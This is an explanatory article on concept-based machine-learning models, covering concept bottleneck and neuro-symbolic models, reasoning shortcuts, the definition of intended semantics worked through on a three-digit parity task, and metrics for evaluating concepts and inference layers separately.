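# Intended semantics in concept-based models: when learned concepts and the reasoning over them are both right

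## Concept-based models and what their concepts are supposed to mean

A concept-based model is a machine-learning classifier that works in two steps. First, a concept extractor takes a raw input, such as a photograph, and outputs values for a short list of properties, called concepts. Then an inference layer predicts a label from those values alone. Every prediction is thus based on a description in terms that people use themselves. An ordinary neural network also computes many intermediate values, but they have no names, and people can't read a reason for the prediction directly from them.

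*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, gives a simple example of a car's dashboard camera with three yes-or-no concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. For one image, the extractor might output a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The inference layer holds the rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If it treats the concepts as independent, it adds up the probabilities of every combination that includes a red light, a pedestrian or both. The sum is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92, so the model outputs "stop".

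The label is correct if the light really is red. Even with correct labels, the model's "red light" output may not track red lights, and its inference layer may not combine the concepts as the traffic rule does. A model has the *intended semantics* when its outputs track the concepts they are named after and its inference layer combines those concepts as the rule does.

### Where the names come from

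The most direct way to tie a concept to its name is to have people annotate it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to train almost any neural network on such annotations by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty whenever a unit differs from the human annotation. All information about the input must pass through this narrow layer, the "bottleneck". Their knee x-ray models use ten clinical variables assessed by radiologists, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis in a set of 36,369 records. Their bird models use 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to predict which of 200 species appears in a photograph.

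They trained the two components in three ways. The *independent* version trains them separately, so the inference layer learns from the human annotations and receives the extractor's output only at test time. The *sequential* version trains the extractor first, then trains the inference layer on its predictions. The *joint* version trains both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the annotations count. As λ approaches zero, the annotations stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. Using named concepts sacrificed little accuracy. The joint model had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 on the x-rays, against 0.441 for the ordinary network, and misclassified 19.9% of the bird test images, against 17.5%.

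Annotation is expensive, though, and Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe a spectrum that runs from full human labelling to none. At the unlabelled end stand models such as the self-explaining neural networks that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018. These learn from task labels alone, and their concepts are whatever intermediate values help to predict the label. The concepts arrive anonymous. A user has to find out afterwards which is which, typically by comparing them with a set of annotated examples. (Some developers take a middle course and let another AI model supply the annotations.)

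Neuro-symbolic models instead rely on a logical formula that ties the concepts to the label. In the driving example, the formula states that the car stops exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because the formula is given in advance, the inference layer doesn't have to be learned. DeepProbLog, the best-known system of this kind, applies the formula with probabilistic logic, which is the sum worked out above. Other systems use fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, or turn the formula into a training penalty. Marconato and colleagues note that the main architectures predict the same label, the one plain logic gives, once the extractor puts all its probability on a single combination of concepts. Some neuro-symbolic models learn the formula from data, which makes it as uncertain as the concepts.

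Developers usually train neuro-symbolic models on task labels only. The concepts have names before training starts, because the formula contains the symbols "pedestrian" and "red light". Nothing in the training forces these symbols to have the meanings their names suggest, although a programmer will naturally assume they do, as in a hand-written program.

### Correct labels from wrong concepts

Suppose the rule is fixed and correct, and the extractor learns only from the labels "stop" and "go". The table compares two faulty extractors with the actual scene. One swaps the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian". The other merges them, so its "red light" output fires for either object and its "pedestrian" output never fires.

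| In the scene | Output of the swapping extractor | Output of the merging extractor | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | go |
| pedestrian only | red light only | red light only | stop |
| red light only | pedestrian only | red light only | stop |
| both | both | red light only | stop |

Both faulty extractors produce the correct label in every row. This is called a *reasoning shortcut*, in which wrong concepts still yield correct training labels under a fixed, correct rule. More data of the same kind would not remove it, since the table already contains every combination of the two concepts. The shortcut is possible because the rule gives several combinations the same label and the extractor is flexible enough to learn any mapping that fits.

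A trained model could still learn the right mapping. Marconato and colleagues cite many benchmark studies in which models trained in the standard way learned shortcuts, but they concede that it is hard to tell how often this happens in real applications. Shortcuts harm people who use the concepts, though Marconato and colleagues point out that a user who wants only accurate labels that obey the rule is unharmed.

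### What people do with the concepts

The first use is reading an explanation. If the inference layer is a weighted sum, the explanation lists the concept values and their weights. If it is a formula, the explanation names the concepts that triggered the rule. When a person is on the road and no traffic light is in view, a model with either faulty extractor from the table correctly decides to stop, but the explanation wrongly attributes the stop to a red light.

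Users also want to correct concepts by hand. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can overwrite that value and let the inference layer recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this on the x-rays by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated ones. Correcting just two of the ten reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when a model has learned the wrong concepts, a true correction can make a safe decision dangerous. In the driving model with the swapped concepts and the same lone pedestrian, a user may notice that there is no red light and set "red light" to zero. Both concepts are then zero, so the rule outputs "go" with a person in front of the car. The decision becomes safe again only if the user also notices that the "pedestrian" concept is wrong and corrects it.

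A milder version of this happened in the x-ray experiments. With λ at 0.01, so that the label counted far more than the annotations, the joint model learned concepts that matched the true ones less well, and replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly *increased* the error. A correction may also fail because of how the inference layer handles true concept values. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less when they replaced a small neural network with a linear inference layer, although label and concept accuracy before correction were similar. They could not explain the difference, but concluded that the two accuracies together do not determine how well a model responds to correction.

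Formal verification is the most demanding use. An engineer states a property, such as "the vehicle never proceeds when there is a pedestrian on the road", and automated reasoning tools try to prove that the model satisfies it. The proof needs a definition of "pedestrian" that a computer can process, and the trained extractor supplies it. An ambulance, for example, may be allowed to pass red lights in an emergency but still have to stop for pedestrians. With the swapping extractor, the tools can prove that the ambulance stops whenever the "pedestrian" output is on. But a lone pedestrian turns on the "red light" output instead, so in an emergency the ambulance drives on, even though the proof about the "pedestrian" output is valid. Marconato and colleagues use the same ambulance to show the danger of reusing an extractor under a new rule. The shortcut went unnoticed under the old rule because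 following that rule didn't require telling pedestrians from red lights.

### What would make a concept true

To call a concept wrong, one needs something to compare it with. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, follow earlier work on shortcuts and assume a process that generates the data. First come the *ground-truth concepts*, written g: in this scene there is a pedestrian and no red light. These give rise to an image x, along with everything the concepts leave out, such as the weather or the colour of the pedestrian's coat. A rule applied to the same g gives the label y. In symbols,

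p(x, y) = Σ p(g) · p(x | g) · p(y | g),

where the sum runs over all combinations g of concept values. The training data contain x and y. The model never sees g.

Averaging an extractor's output over all images that share the same true concepts gives a map from true concepts to predicted ones, which Bortolotti and colleagues write as α (alpha). This map describes the extractor without referring to pixels. The second and third columns of the table above are two such maps.

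The theory then requires two assumptions. The first is that every image has exactly one correct combination of concept values, which a good enough extractor could recover from the image. This fails when a pedestrian is hidden behind a lorry. The second is that the concepts determine the label, so the true rule never gives one combination two different labels. A vocabulary that contains red lights but no pedestrians breaks this assumption, because "no red light" would then go with "stop" in some scenes and "go" in others.

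Digit puzzles and simplified driving tasks mostly satisfy both assumptions, but annotated photographs fit them less well. Koh and colleagues assigned attributes in their bird data by majority vote within each species, so a photograph that doesn't show the wing still has a wing colour label. Bortolotti and colleagues list the two assumptions among the limitations of their work and say that relaxing them is technically hard. The process is best treated as a reference point that makes "correct" well defined, and users of concepts do not always need to assume so much. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling can help predict an arthritis grade without causing it.

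The process also leaves open which concepts to use. A driving task may have "pedestrian" and "cyclist" as separate concepts or a single concept "person on the road", and both vocabularies can be valid if the assumptions hold. A finer vocabulary may allow more shortcuts than a coarser one. Whether a model has the intended semantics therefore always depends on the chosen list of concepts.

### From single failures to a definition

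Researchers began to doubt the concepts soon after the first bottleneck models appeared. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found that the trained concepts did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input. According to Sinha and Zhang's summary, the evidence came from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an output; the maps for a concept also highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as the background. Other work that year reported leakage, where a concept's output carries information beyond the concept it is named after. These studies documented particular failures without formally defining what success would be.

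Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, supplied a definition for the concepts. They start from the person who has to understand the model, and imagine giving that person a set of knobs, one for each property of the scene, along with a display of the model's concepts. If turning the "colour" knob visibly moves one output and no other knob disturbs it, the person can transfer the name "colour" to that output. Two conditions make this work:

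- Each learned concept depends on a single true factor, and stays put when someone forces the other factors to change.
- As the factor increases, the learned concept moves on average in one direction only, always up or always down.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement in the literature on learned representations. It is not enough for name transfer, because an output could depend on size alone and still scramble the order of sizes so thoroughly that no one could tell what a given value meant. The second condition rules out such scrambling but allows harmless changes, such as a different scale. Together, the two conditions also rule out leakage, which ordinary concept accuracy can miss.

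The human vocabulary in this framework may differ from the factors that generated the image. "Intraepithelial" may be an essential concept for a doctor but meaningless to the patient, and most people judge an apple's ripeness by its redness without knowing the biology behind it. The approach above, based on the generating process, instead measures a model against one fixed set of ground-truth concepts. The fixed set makes it possible to count failures, but it doesn't address whose concepts they are.

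The 2023 framework leaves out the inference layer. If every pedestrian in the training data stood at a red light, an extractor could separate pedestrians from red lights perfectly and satisfy both conditions, while the inference layer learned to stop only for red lights. The model would predict every training label correctly, but the car would not stop for a pedestrian where there was no red light. Research on reasoning shortcuts could not catch this case either, because it assumed that the rule was fixed and correct and that only the concepts could be wrong.

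Bortolotti and colleagues define a model as having the intended semantics if its learned concepts match the true ones up to reordering and one-to-one renaming, and its inference layer applies the true rule, adjusted for that reordering and renaming. They call a model that fits the labels perfectly but fails either condition a *joint reasoning shortcut*. The car that ignores pedestrians away from traffic lights is an example, even though its concepts are all correct.

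## The definition, checked by hand on a three-digit task

The definition of intended semantics is easiest to follow on a task small enough to write out in full. The input is two images of handwritten digits, each a 0, 1 or 2, and the label is "odd" or "even", depending on their sum. Bortolotti and colleagues use the version with digits from 0 to 9 as their running example, and shrink it to these three digits to illustrate the definition.

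The true concepts are the two digits. They can form nine combinations, so the true rule, β* (beta-star), is a table with nine cells.

| β* | second digit 0 | second digit 1 | second digit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first digit 0** | even | odd | even |
| **first digit 1** | odd | even | odd |
| **first digit 2** | even | odd | even |

The sum is odd when one digit is a 1 and the other isn't, which is the case in four of the nine cells.

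### The maps α and β

Neither the concept extractor, f, nor the inference layer, ω (omega), is easy to compare with the truth directly. The extractor works on pixels, and the inference layer accepts infinitely many mixtures of probabilities. The definition therefore replaces the extractor with the map α introduced earlier, and the inference layer with a similar map, β:

α(g) = the average of f(x) over all images x that show the digits g

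β(c) = the output of ω when all the probability is on the combination c

If the extractor reads every 0 and every 1 correctly, α(0, 1) puts probability 1 on the combination (0, 1). If it misreads a tenth of the 1s as 2s, α(0, 1) puts 0.9 on (0, 1) and 0.1 on (0, 2).

On this task, β is again a table with nine cells, but its rows and columns stand for the digits the model predicts, not the digits in the images. The table doesn't record how the inference layer handles uncertainty, so a fuzzy-logic layer and a probabilistic-logic layer can have the same β.

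When α gives definite values, the model's label for images showing g is β(α(g)). The extractor reads the digits as α(g), and the model's own table β gives the label for those values.

### The two equations

Let k be the number of concepts, here two. A model has the intended semantics if there are a reordering π (pi) of the k concepts and k one-to-one functions ψ₁, …, ψₖ (psi) such that

α = ψ ∘ P and β = β* ∘ P⁻¹ ∘ ψ⁻¹.

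The sign ∘ chains functions together, and the rightmost function acts first. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- P carries out the reordering π. With two digits, it either leaves them in place or exchanges them, so that (0, 1) becomes (1, 0).
- ψ renames the values, one position at a time: ψ(c) = (ψ₁(c₁), ψ₂(c₂)). Each ψᵢ depends only on the value in its own position and never gives two values the same new name.
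- P⁻¹ and ψ⁻¹ undo the reordering and the renaming.

The first equation is the condition of concept correctness, and the second is the condition of reasoning fidelity.

Suppose that P swaps the digits and that both renaming functions turn 0 into 1, 1 into 2 and 2 into 0. The images show a 0 and then a 1. P turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and ψ turns that into (2, 1), which is what the extractor outputs. The inference layer has to undo both steps. It applies ψ⁻¹ to get (1, 0), then P⁻¹ to get (0, 1), and β* gives the label "odd".

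Both equations must use the same P and the same ψ. If the inference layer undoes a different renaming from the one its extractor applied, it does not satisfy the definition, even if its table would be right for another extractor.

The paper's appendix has P ∘ ψ where the main text has ψ ∘ P. The two can produce different outputs for a given ψ, but they describe the same set of models. This is because renaming and then reordering gives the same result as reordering and then renaming, if each renaming function moves with its digit.

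The definition is strict if taken literally. P and ψ produce definite values, so an extractor that misreads one digit in a hundred violates the first equation. For trained models, the practical question is how closely they satisfy the definition.

### Four models on all nine inputs

The *literal* model maps each digit to itself and uses the table β*. The *renamed* model maps 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0 in both positions, and its table fits this renaming. The *merging* model maps both 0 and 2 to 0, maps 1 to itself, and uses β*. The *one-error* model maps each digit to itself, but its table has "even" instead of "odd" in the cell (0, 1).

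The renamed model's table follows from the second equation. Its symbol 0 stands for a true 2, its 1 for a true 0 and its 2 for a true 1. The cell (0, 2), for example, stands for the true digits 2 and 1, whose sum is odd.

| β of the renamed model | second concept 0 | second concept 1 | second concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first concept 0** | even | even | odd |
| **first concept 1** | even | even | odd |
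| **first concept 2** | odd | odd | even |

Every cell in this table is correct for the symbols of this model, but the table is wrong if the symbols are read as numbers, because the cell (0, 1) contains "even" and 0 + 1 is odd.

The next table follows all nine combinations through the four models. Each entry shows the extractor's output and then the resulting label.

| True digits | True label | Literal | Renamed | Merging | One-error |
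|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | even | 0, 0: even | 1, 1: even | 0, 0: even | 0, 0: even |
| 0, 1 | odd | 0, 1: odd | 1, 2: odd | 0, 1: odd | 0, 1: **even** |
| 0, 2 | even | 0, 2: even | 1, 0: even | 0, 0: even | 0, 2: even |
| 1, 0 | odd | 1, 0: odd | 2, 1: odd | 1, 0: odd | 1, 0: odd |
| 1, 1 | even | 1, 1: even | 2, 2: even | 1, 1: even | 1, 1: even |
| 1, 2 | odd | 1, 2: odd | 2, 0: odd | 1, 0: odd | 1, 2: odd |
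| 2, 0 | even | 2, 0: even | 0, 1: even | 0, 0: even | 2, 0: even |
| 2, 1 | odd | 2, 1: odd | 0, 2: odd | 0, 1: odd | 2, 1: odd |
| 2, 2 | even | 2, 2: even | 0, 0: even | 0, 0: even | 2, 2: even |

The literal model satisfies both equations with P and ψ that change nothing. The renamed model satisfies them with the renaming just described. Its extractor and its table depend on each other. With the ordinary table β*, the same extractor would produce wrong labels for the four digit pairs (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 1).

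The merging model labels all nine combinations correctly but still fails the definition. A one-to-one function cannot map both 0 and 2 to 0, so no choice of P and ψ satisfies the first equation. This is an example of concept collapse, in which several true values become one learned value. The inference layer is correct, since it matches the true rule in every cell. The extractor distinguishes only parity, so it would be perfect if the chosen concepts for each image were just "odd" and "even".

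In the one-error model, the concepts are right and only the table is wrong. Since α reads every digit as itself, the first equation holds only if P and ψ change nothing. The second equation then requires β to equal β*, but the two differ in the cell (0, 1).

Between them, the merging model and the one-error model show that the two conditions are independent. Either can hold while the other fails.

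### How the equations relate to correct labels

Bortolotti and colleagues derive their definition from two requirements. The first, *disentanglement*, is that each learned concept corresponds to a single true concept, up to a transformation that can be undone. The second, *generalization*, is that α and β together always predict correctly, including for combinations that never occurred in training. The equation for α expresses the first requirement. The second requirement is about labels, whereas the equation for β is about the inference layer alone.

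One direction of the link is a lemma in the paper's appendix. Insert the two equations into each other, and everything except the true rule cancels:

β(α(g)) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(ψ(P(g))))) = β*(g) for every g.

A model with the intended semantics therefore labels all nine combinations correctly, even if training covered only some of them. The lemma applies to new combinations of digits but not to unfamiliar handwriting, because α averages over the images that the assumed process generates.

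The other direction needs a correct α. Suppose that α = ψ ∘ P and that the model labels every combination correctly. Because α is one-to-one on nine combinations, each possible output c comes from exactly one g, namely g = α⁻¹(c). Then

β(c) = β(α(g)) = β*(g)

= β*(α⁻¹(c)) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

which is the second equation. Once the concepts are right and the labels are right everywhere, the inference layer has no freedom left. The two equations together are thus equivalent to the two requirements together.

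The argument would work for any one-to-one α, but disentanglement requires more. Consider an extractor whose first concept is the first digit and whose second concept is the sum of both digits modulo 3. It maps the digits (1, 2) to (1, 0). No information is lost, because subtracting the first concept from the second modulo 3 recovers the second digit, and an inference layer that does this can label everything correctly. But the second concept now changes whenever *either* digit changes, so nobody could call it "second digit". Of the 362,880 one-to-one maps on the nine combinations, only 72 have the form ψ ∘ P, since there are two orders and six renamings for each of the two positions (2 × 6 × 6).

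With the merging model, the argument fails at its first step. The extractor never outputs a 2, so the five cells of β that involve a 2 are never used. Those cells could contain anything, so 2⁵ = 32 different tables produce all nine correct labels. For example, changing cell (2, 2) to "odd" gives a table with five odd cells, whereas renaming or reordering the parity rule only moves its four odd cells. This altered model has both wrong concepts and a wrong rule, but its labels are correct for every possible input, so no test of labels alone could expose it.

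### Equivalent models

Bortolotti and colleagues also extend the definition to compare any two models. A model (α, β) is equivalent to another model (α′, β′) if α is α′ followed by a renaming and reordering, and β undoes both before applying β′. They prove that this is an equivalence relation. First, every model is equivalent to itself, since the renaming and reordering can leave everything unchanged. Second, the relation holds in both directions, since every renaming and reordering can be undone. Third, if one model is equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, the first is equivalent to the third, because two such changes in a row amount to a single change of the same kind.

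All possible models therefore fall into separate groups. The models with the intended semantics form the group that contains the literal model. On the three-digit task, this group has 72 members, one for each α of the form ψ ∘ P.

Models in the same group share faults as well as correctness. A merging model that outputs 2 for both even digits is equivalent to one that outputs 0 for both, but neither is equivalent to the literal model. The relation therefore separates differences in naming from differences in what a model can distinguish and how it reasons.

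### When a failure is a joint reasoning shortcut

A joint reasoning shortcut lacks the intended semantics but fits the training labels perfectly. Bortolotti and colleagues define a perfect fit as reaching the maximum log-likelihood, where the log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The true rule assigns exactly one label to each combination, so the maximum is log 1 = 0. A model reaches it only by giving the correct label a probability of 1 on essentially every training example.

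This condition excludes models that are badly trained. An extractor that confuses some 1s with 2s, and produces wrong labels as a result, lacks the intended semantics, but it isn't a shortcut. More training on the same labels can improve it. A joint reasoning shortcut is already at the optimum of the training objective, so no change to the model can improve the objective further.

The merging model is a joint reasoning shortcut whatever the training set contains, because it never mislabels anything. Whether the one-error model is also a shortcut depends on whether the training set contains images of a 0 followed by a 1. If it does, the model gives their correct label a probability of zero, so its log-likelihood is negative infinity. If it doesn't, the model fits the data perfectly and is a joint reasoning shortcut, even though its semantics are the same in both cases.

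A shortcut can also mix the literal extractor with the merging one. For example, an extractor might read half of the 2s as 2 and the other half as 0, combined with the true parity rule. For images of a 2 and a 1, α puts probability 0.5 on (2, 1) and 0.5 on (0, 1). Both pairs have an odd sum, so the label is always correct, and this extractor fits the training labels as well as the other two.

On the three-digit task, an ordinary reasoning shortcut, which occurs under a fixed and correct rule, is almost a special case of a joint reasoning shortcut.

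### A swap that satisfies the definition

A model can keep the parity rule fixed while its extractor swaps 0 and 2, outputting 2 for every 0, 0 for every 2, and 1 for every 1. The first equation holds because the swap is a one-to-one renaming. The second equation requires β to equal β* after the swap is undone. Since 0 and 2 are both even, undoing the swap doesn't change any cell of the parity table, so β = β* satisfies the equation and the model has the intended semantics.

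The paper's count of shortcuts for fixed rules doesn't match its definition of intended semantics. Bortolotti and colleagues count the maps α that produce correct labels under β* and subtract one, for the identity, so every other map counts as a shortcut, including the swap. In the proof, they write that for regular reasoning shortcuts only the identity combined with β* has the intended semantics. But 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 extractors satisfy the definition with the parity table unchanged. An extractor may swap 0 and 2 or not in each of the two positions, and it may also exchange the positions, because a sum doesn't depend on order. The count for learned rules doesn't have this problem, since it subtracts all 72 models with the intended semantics.

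The most plausible explanation is that the paper uses two standards. The corollary is meant to reproduce the count from earlier work on fixed rules, which requires α to be the identity. Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as any α other than the identity that still yields the correct labels. Their example is two bits labeled "different" or "equal" (XOR). Flipping both bits turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 0) into (1, 1), so the label never changes. If the extractor has to treat each bit separately and in the same way, this flip is the only shortcut left. They count it as a shortcut, but it isn't one under the definition of intended semantics because it only renames the bit values.

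Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) focus on one-to-one renamings in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They ask whether a set of logical rules leaves exactly one possible meaning for each symbol, and count any other one-to-one assignment the rules permit as a shortcut. They prove that the meanings can be unique only if no swap of two values turns one permitted assignment into another. Parity fails this test because swapping 0 and 2 leaves it unchanged. Some rules pass the test but still allow rotations of three or more values, so passing doesn't guarantee unique meanings. They trace such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules.

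### What a renaming means for the reader

The two standards suit different users. Correctness up to reordering and renaming is enough for users who have to match anonymous concepts with annotated examples anyway, because the matching gives them a complete dictionary that makes the renamed model as readable as the literal one. Users of a neuro-symbolic model, whose formula already names the concepts, have no obvious reason to look for a dictionary and will read "0" as zero.

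With the swapped extractor, that reader gets false explanations. For images of a 0 and a 1, the model gives the correct label "odd" and the explanation that the digits are 2 and 1. Correcting the 2 to a 0 by hand leaves the label correct, since the parity stays the same. But a programmer who reuses the extractor to add the digits will get 3 instead of 1.

In the renamed model, a well-meant correction can turn a correct label into a wrong one. For images of a 1 and a 0, the extractor outputs (2, 1), and the table correctly gives "odd". A user who assumes the symbols have their usual meanings sees a 1 in the first image and changes the "2" to "1". The model's table then gives "even", its label for (1, 1). A user with the dictionary would know that "2" is this model's name for a one and leave it unchanged.

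In the driving example, the extractor that exchanges "red light" and "pedestrian" also satisfies the definition of intended semantics, because exchanging two concepts is a reordering and the rule "stop for either" is the same in both orders. Yet this extractor sends an ambulance towards a pedestrian once a new rule lets the ambulance pass red lights. The ambulance would be safe if the engineer applied the same exchange to the new rule before installing it. The merging extractor fails the definition, and no translation could repair it, because it no longer separates the two objects. The definition therefore identifies the models whose concepts a translation can correct, but it does not guarantee that anyone knows the translation.

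In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) make the translation between a model's symbols and a person's part of the requirements for interpretability. They consider a translation sound if it preserves concepts, so that both symbols apply to the same objects, as "black" and "noir" do. For the swapped extractor, translating "0" as "two" is sound, but translating it as "zero" is not. Whether a person can read the concepts then depends on both the model and the translation that person uses.

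The task labels can't determine the right translation, because every pair of images gets the same label whether or not the extractor swaps 0 and 2. A single image annotated as a 2 rules out the swap if the extractor is known to be one-to-one and to read both positions the same way. Takemura and colleagues find that in favourable cases the number of annotations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible meanings.

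Without annotations, a model can at least avoid false precision. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) proposes giving equal probability to all the concept values that the labels cannot distinguish. For images of a 2 and a 1, that means a quarter each for (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). A model that treats the two digits as independent cannot express this distribution, because it would have to give each digit a probability of one half of being a 1, which would also put a quarter on (1, 1), whose sum is even. A model that can express it will not mislead anyone who reads its concepts, but those concepts will contain no more information than the label.

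## Measuring the concepts and the reasoning separately

To check whether a model has the intended semantics, an evaluator needs test inputs that people have annotated with the true concepts, because labels alone are not enough. Bortolotti and colleagues use such inputs to compute four metrics for each model: F1(Y) for the labels, F1(C) for the concepts, Cls(C) for concept collapse, and F1(β) for the inference layer.

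An F1 score combines two proportions. For the label "odd", precision is the share of the model's "odd" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of truly odd inputs that the model labels "odd". Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The evaluator calculates F1 for each label and takes the plain average, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 90% of driving scenes call for "stop", a model that always answers "stop" has an accuracy of 0.90. Its F1 is 0.95 for "stop" and 0 for "go", which averages to 0.47.

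### Matching symbols to digits

Concepts learned without annotations have no names, so computing F1(C) first requires a dictionary. Suppose an extractor for the digits 0, 1 and 2 is run on 300 test images, 100 of each digit. The confusion matrix below shows the counts of its outputs.

| True digit | Symbol 0 | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| **1** | 10 | 10 | 80 |
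| **2** | 90 | 0 | 10 |

This extractor mostly just renames the digits. Its symbols are nearly always wrong if they are read with their usual meanings, so its F1(C) is 0.07.

To find the renaming, Bortolotti and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation between each true value and each predicted value. Here the two variables are "the image shows digit i" and "the extractor outputs symbol j", each 1 or 0. Every row and column of this matrix adds up to 100, so the correlation for a cell with count n is 0.015n − 0.5. This gives 0.85 for the cells with 90 images, 0.70 for the cell with 80, −0.35 for those with 10, and −0.50 for the empty cells.

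The evaluator then looks for the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. Matching digit 0 with symbol 1, digit 1 with symbol 2 and digit 2 with symbol 0 gives 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.85 = 2.40, while the next best matching totals only 0.15. The number of possible matchings grows from six for three digits to 3,628,800 for ten, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one without trying them all.

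With this dictionary, the F1 scores for the three digits are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.90, so F1(C) is 0.87. If an extractor satisfies concept correctness, the matching recovers its dictionary exactly.

A model can learn a yes-or-no concept with the values swapped, so that its "red light" output is on exactly when there is no red light. This is a harmless renaming, but the output's correlation with the true concept is −1. A search for the highest correlation finds the renaming only if it matches "yes" and "no" as separate values.

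### Counting the symbols in use

The collapse score is

Cls(C) = 1 − p/m,

where p is the number of different values that the extractor outputs at least once on the test set, and m is the number of values that occur there among the true or predicted concepts. The extractor above uses all three symbols, so its score is 1 − 3/3 = 0. The merging extractor from the three-digit task, which outputs 0 for both 0 and 2, scores 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

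The score depends on whether it counts single concepts or whole combinations. An extractor that reduces ten digits to "odd" and "even" uses two of ten digit values, which gives 0.80, but only four of a hundred digit pairs, which gives 0.96. The appendix by Bortolotti and colleagues describes counting whole combinations, but their results on the digit tasks fit a count of single digits better, since several parity models score exactly 0.80. These models also have an F1(C) of 0.07, the value expected for an extractor that detects only parity.

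A low collapse score is weak evidence of correct concepts. Marconato and colleagues point out that an extractor that swaps 0 and 1 collapses nothing, so the score cannot detect the swap. The score is also sensitive to stray predictions. If an extractor reads 99 of 100 twos as 0 and the other one as 2, the symbol 2 counts as used and the score is 0.

### Testing the inference layer without the extractor

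To compute F1(β), the evaluator takes the extractor out of the calculation:

1. Translate the annotated concepts into the model's own symbols, using the dictionary from the matching.
2. Feed these symbols to the inference layer as definite values.
3. Compare the resulting labels with the true ones and compute the F1 score.

Suppose we combine the extractor from the confusion matrix with the renamed model's table, which was built for this renaming. The table gives the correct label for all nine translated pairs, so F1(β) is 1.00.

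The labels this model predicts from images are much worse, with an F1(Y) of 0.77 if all nine digit pairs are equally common and the misreadings of the two images are independent. Since F1(β) is perfect, every label error comes from the extractor, and changing the table would not help.

A model with a fixed, correct rule doesn't need this test, and Bortolotti and colleagues leave the entry blank for DeepProbLog.

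### The four possible outcomes

Concepts and reasoning can each be right or wrong. The table shows one model for each of the four combinations on the three-digit task, scored on all nine pairs. In every case, the training set contains all pairs except a 0 followed by a 1, and the model labels the training pairs perfectly.

| Concepts | Reasoning | Example | F1(Y) | F1(C) | Cls(C) | F1(β) | What exposes the failure |
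|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | renamed model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | no failure |
| right | wrong | "even" in cell (0, 1) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.88 | F1(β) on the missing pair |
| wrong | right | merging extractor, true parity table | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.00 | F1(C) |
| wrong | wrong | merging extractor, unused cells reversed | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.44 | F1(C), then F1(β) with caution |

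In the last example, the table has the wrong label in all five cells that involve the symbol 2, which the merging extractor never outputs.

F1(Y) detects only the wrong cell in the second row, and it does so only because the test includes a pair absent from training. Detecting that the merging extractor confuses 0 and 2 requires annotated concepts.

### Why the true rule cannot replace annotations

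Wrong concepts can produce the right labels when the true rule is applied to them, so checking those labels is not a reliable substitute for annotating the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues describe an extractor for the ten-digit parity task that outputs the remainder of each digit after division by 2, so the digits 7 and 4 become 1 and 0. Both 7 + 4 and 1 + 0 are odd, and the parity agrees for all other pairs too. The extractor therefore passes the check, even though it gives 7 and 3 the same output.

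For a model trained with a fixed rule, this check only repeats the training objective. On the ten-digit task, DeepProbLog with the true parity rule built in reached a label F1(Y) of 0.99 but a concept F1(C) of only 0.43.

The check also rejects good models, such as the renamed model, whose symbols don't fit the ordinary parity rule.

Marconato and colleagues suggest a partial substitute when there are few or no annotations. The developer trains several models with the same fixed rule to high label accuracy and averages their predicted concept probabilities for each image. The entropy of this average measures the uncertainty. If two extractors confidently read the same digit as 0 and as 2, the average is one half for each value and the entropy is 1 bit. If both confidently read it as the same value, the entropy is 0. In a task without shortcuts, all models that fit the labels perfectly must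 agree, so disagreement among such models is a warning sign of shortcuts. Agreement is weak evidence that there are none, because the models may all have learned the same shortcut. When the inference layers are also learned, the extractors can disagree just because they use different names for the same concepts.

Other tools are applied to the task before a model is trained. One of them, countrss, estimates how many shortcuts the rule and the training combinations allow, but it can't predict which of them a particular model will learn.

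### Intervention tests

Replacing predicted concepts with true ones, as Koh and colleagues did with the x-rays, also tests the inference layer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, lists three properties by which researchers usually judge a concept-based model:

- **Task fidelity:** the model's labels are accurate.
- **Concept fidelity:** its predicted concepts match the annotations.
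- **Intervenability:** given the true concepts, it predicts the label that an expert would give for them.

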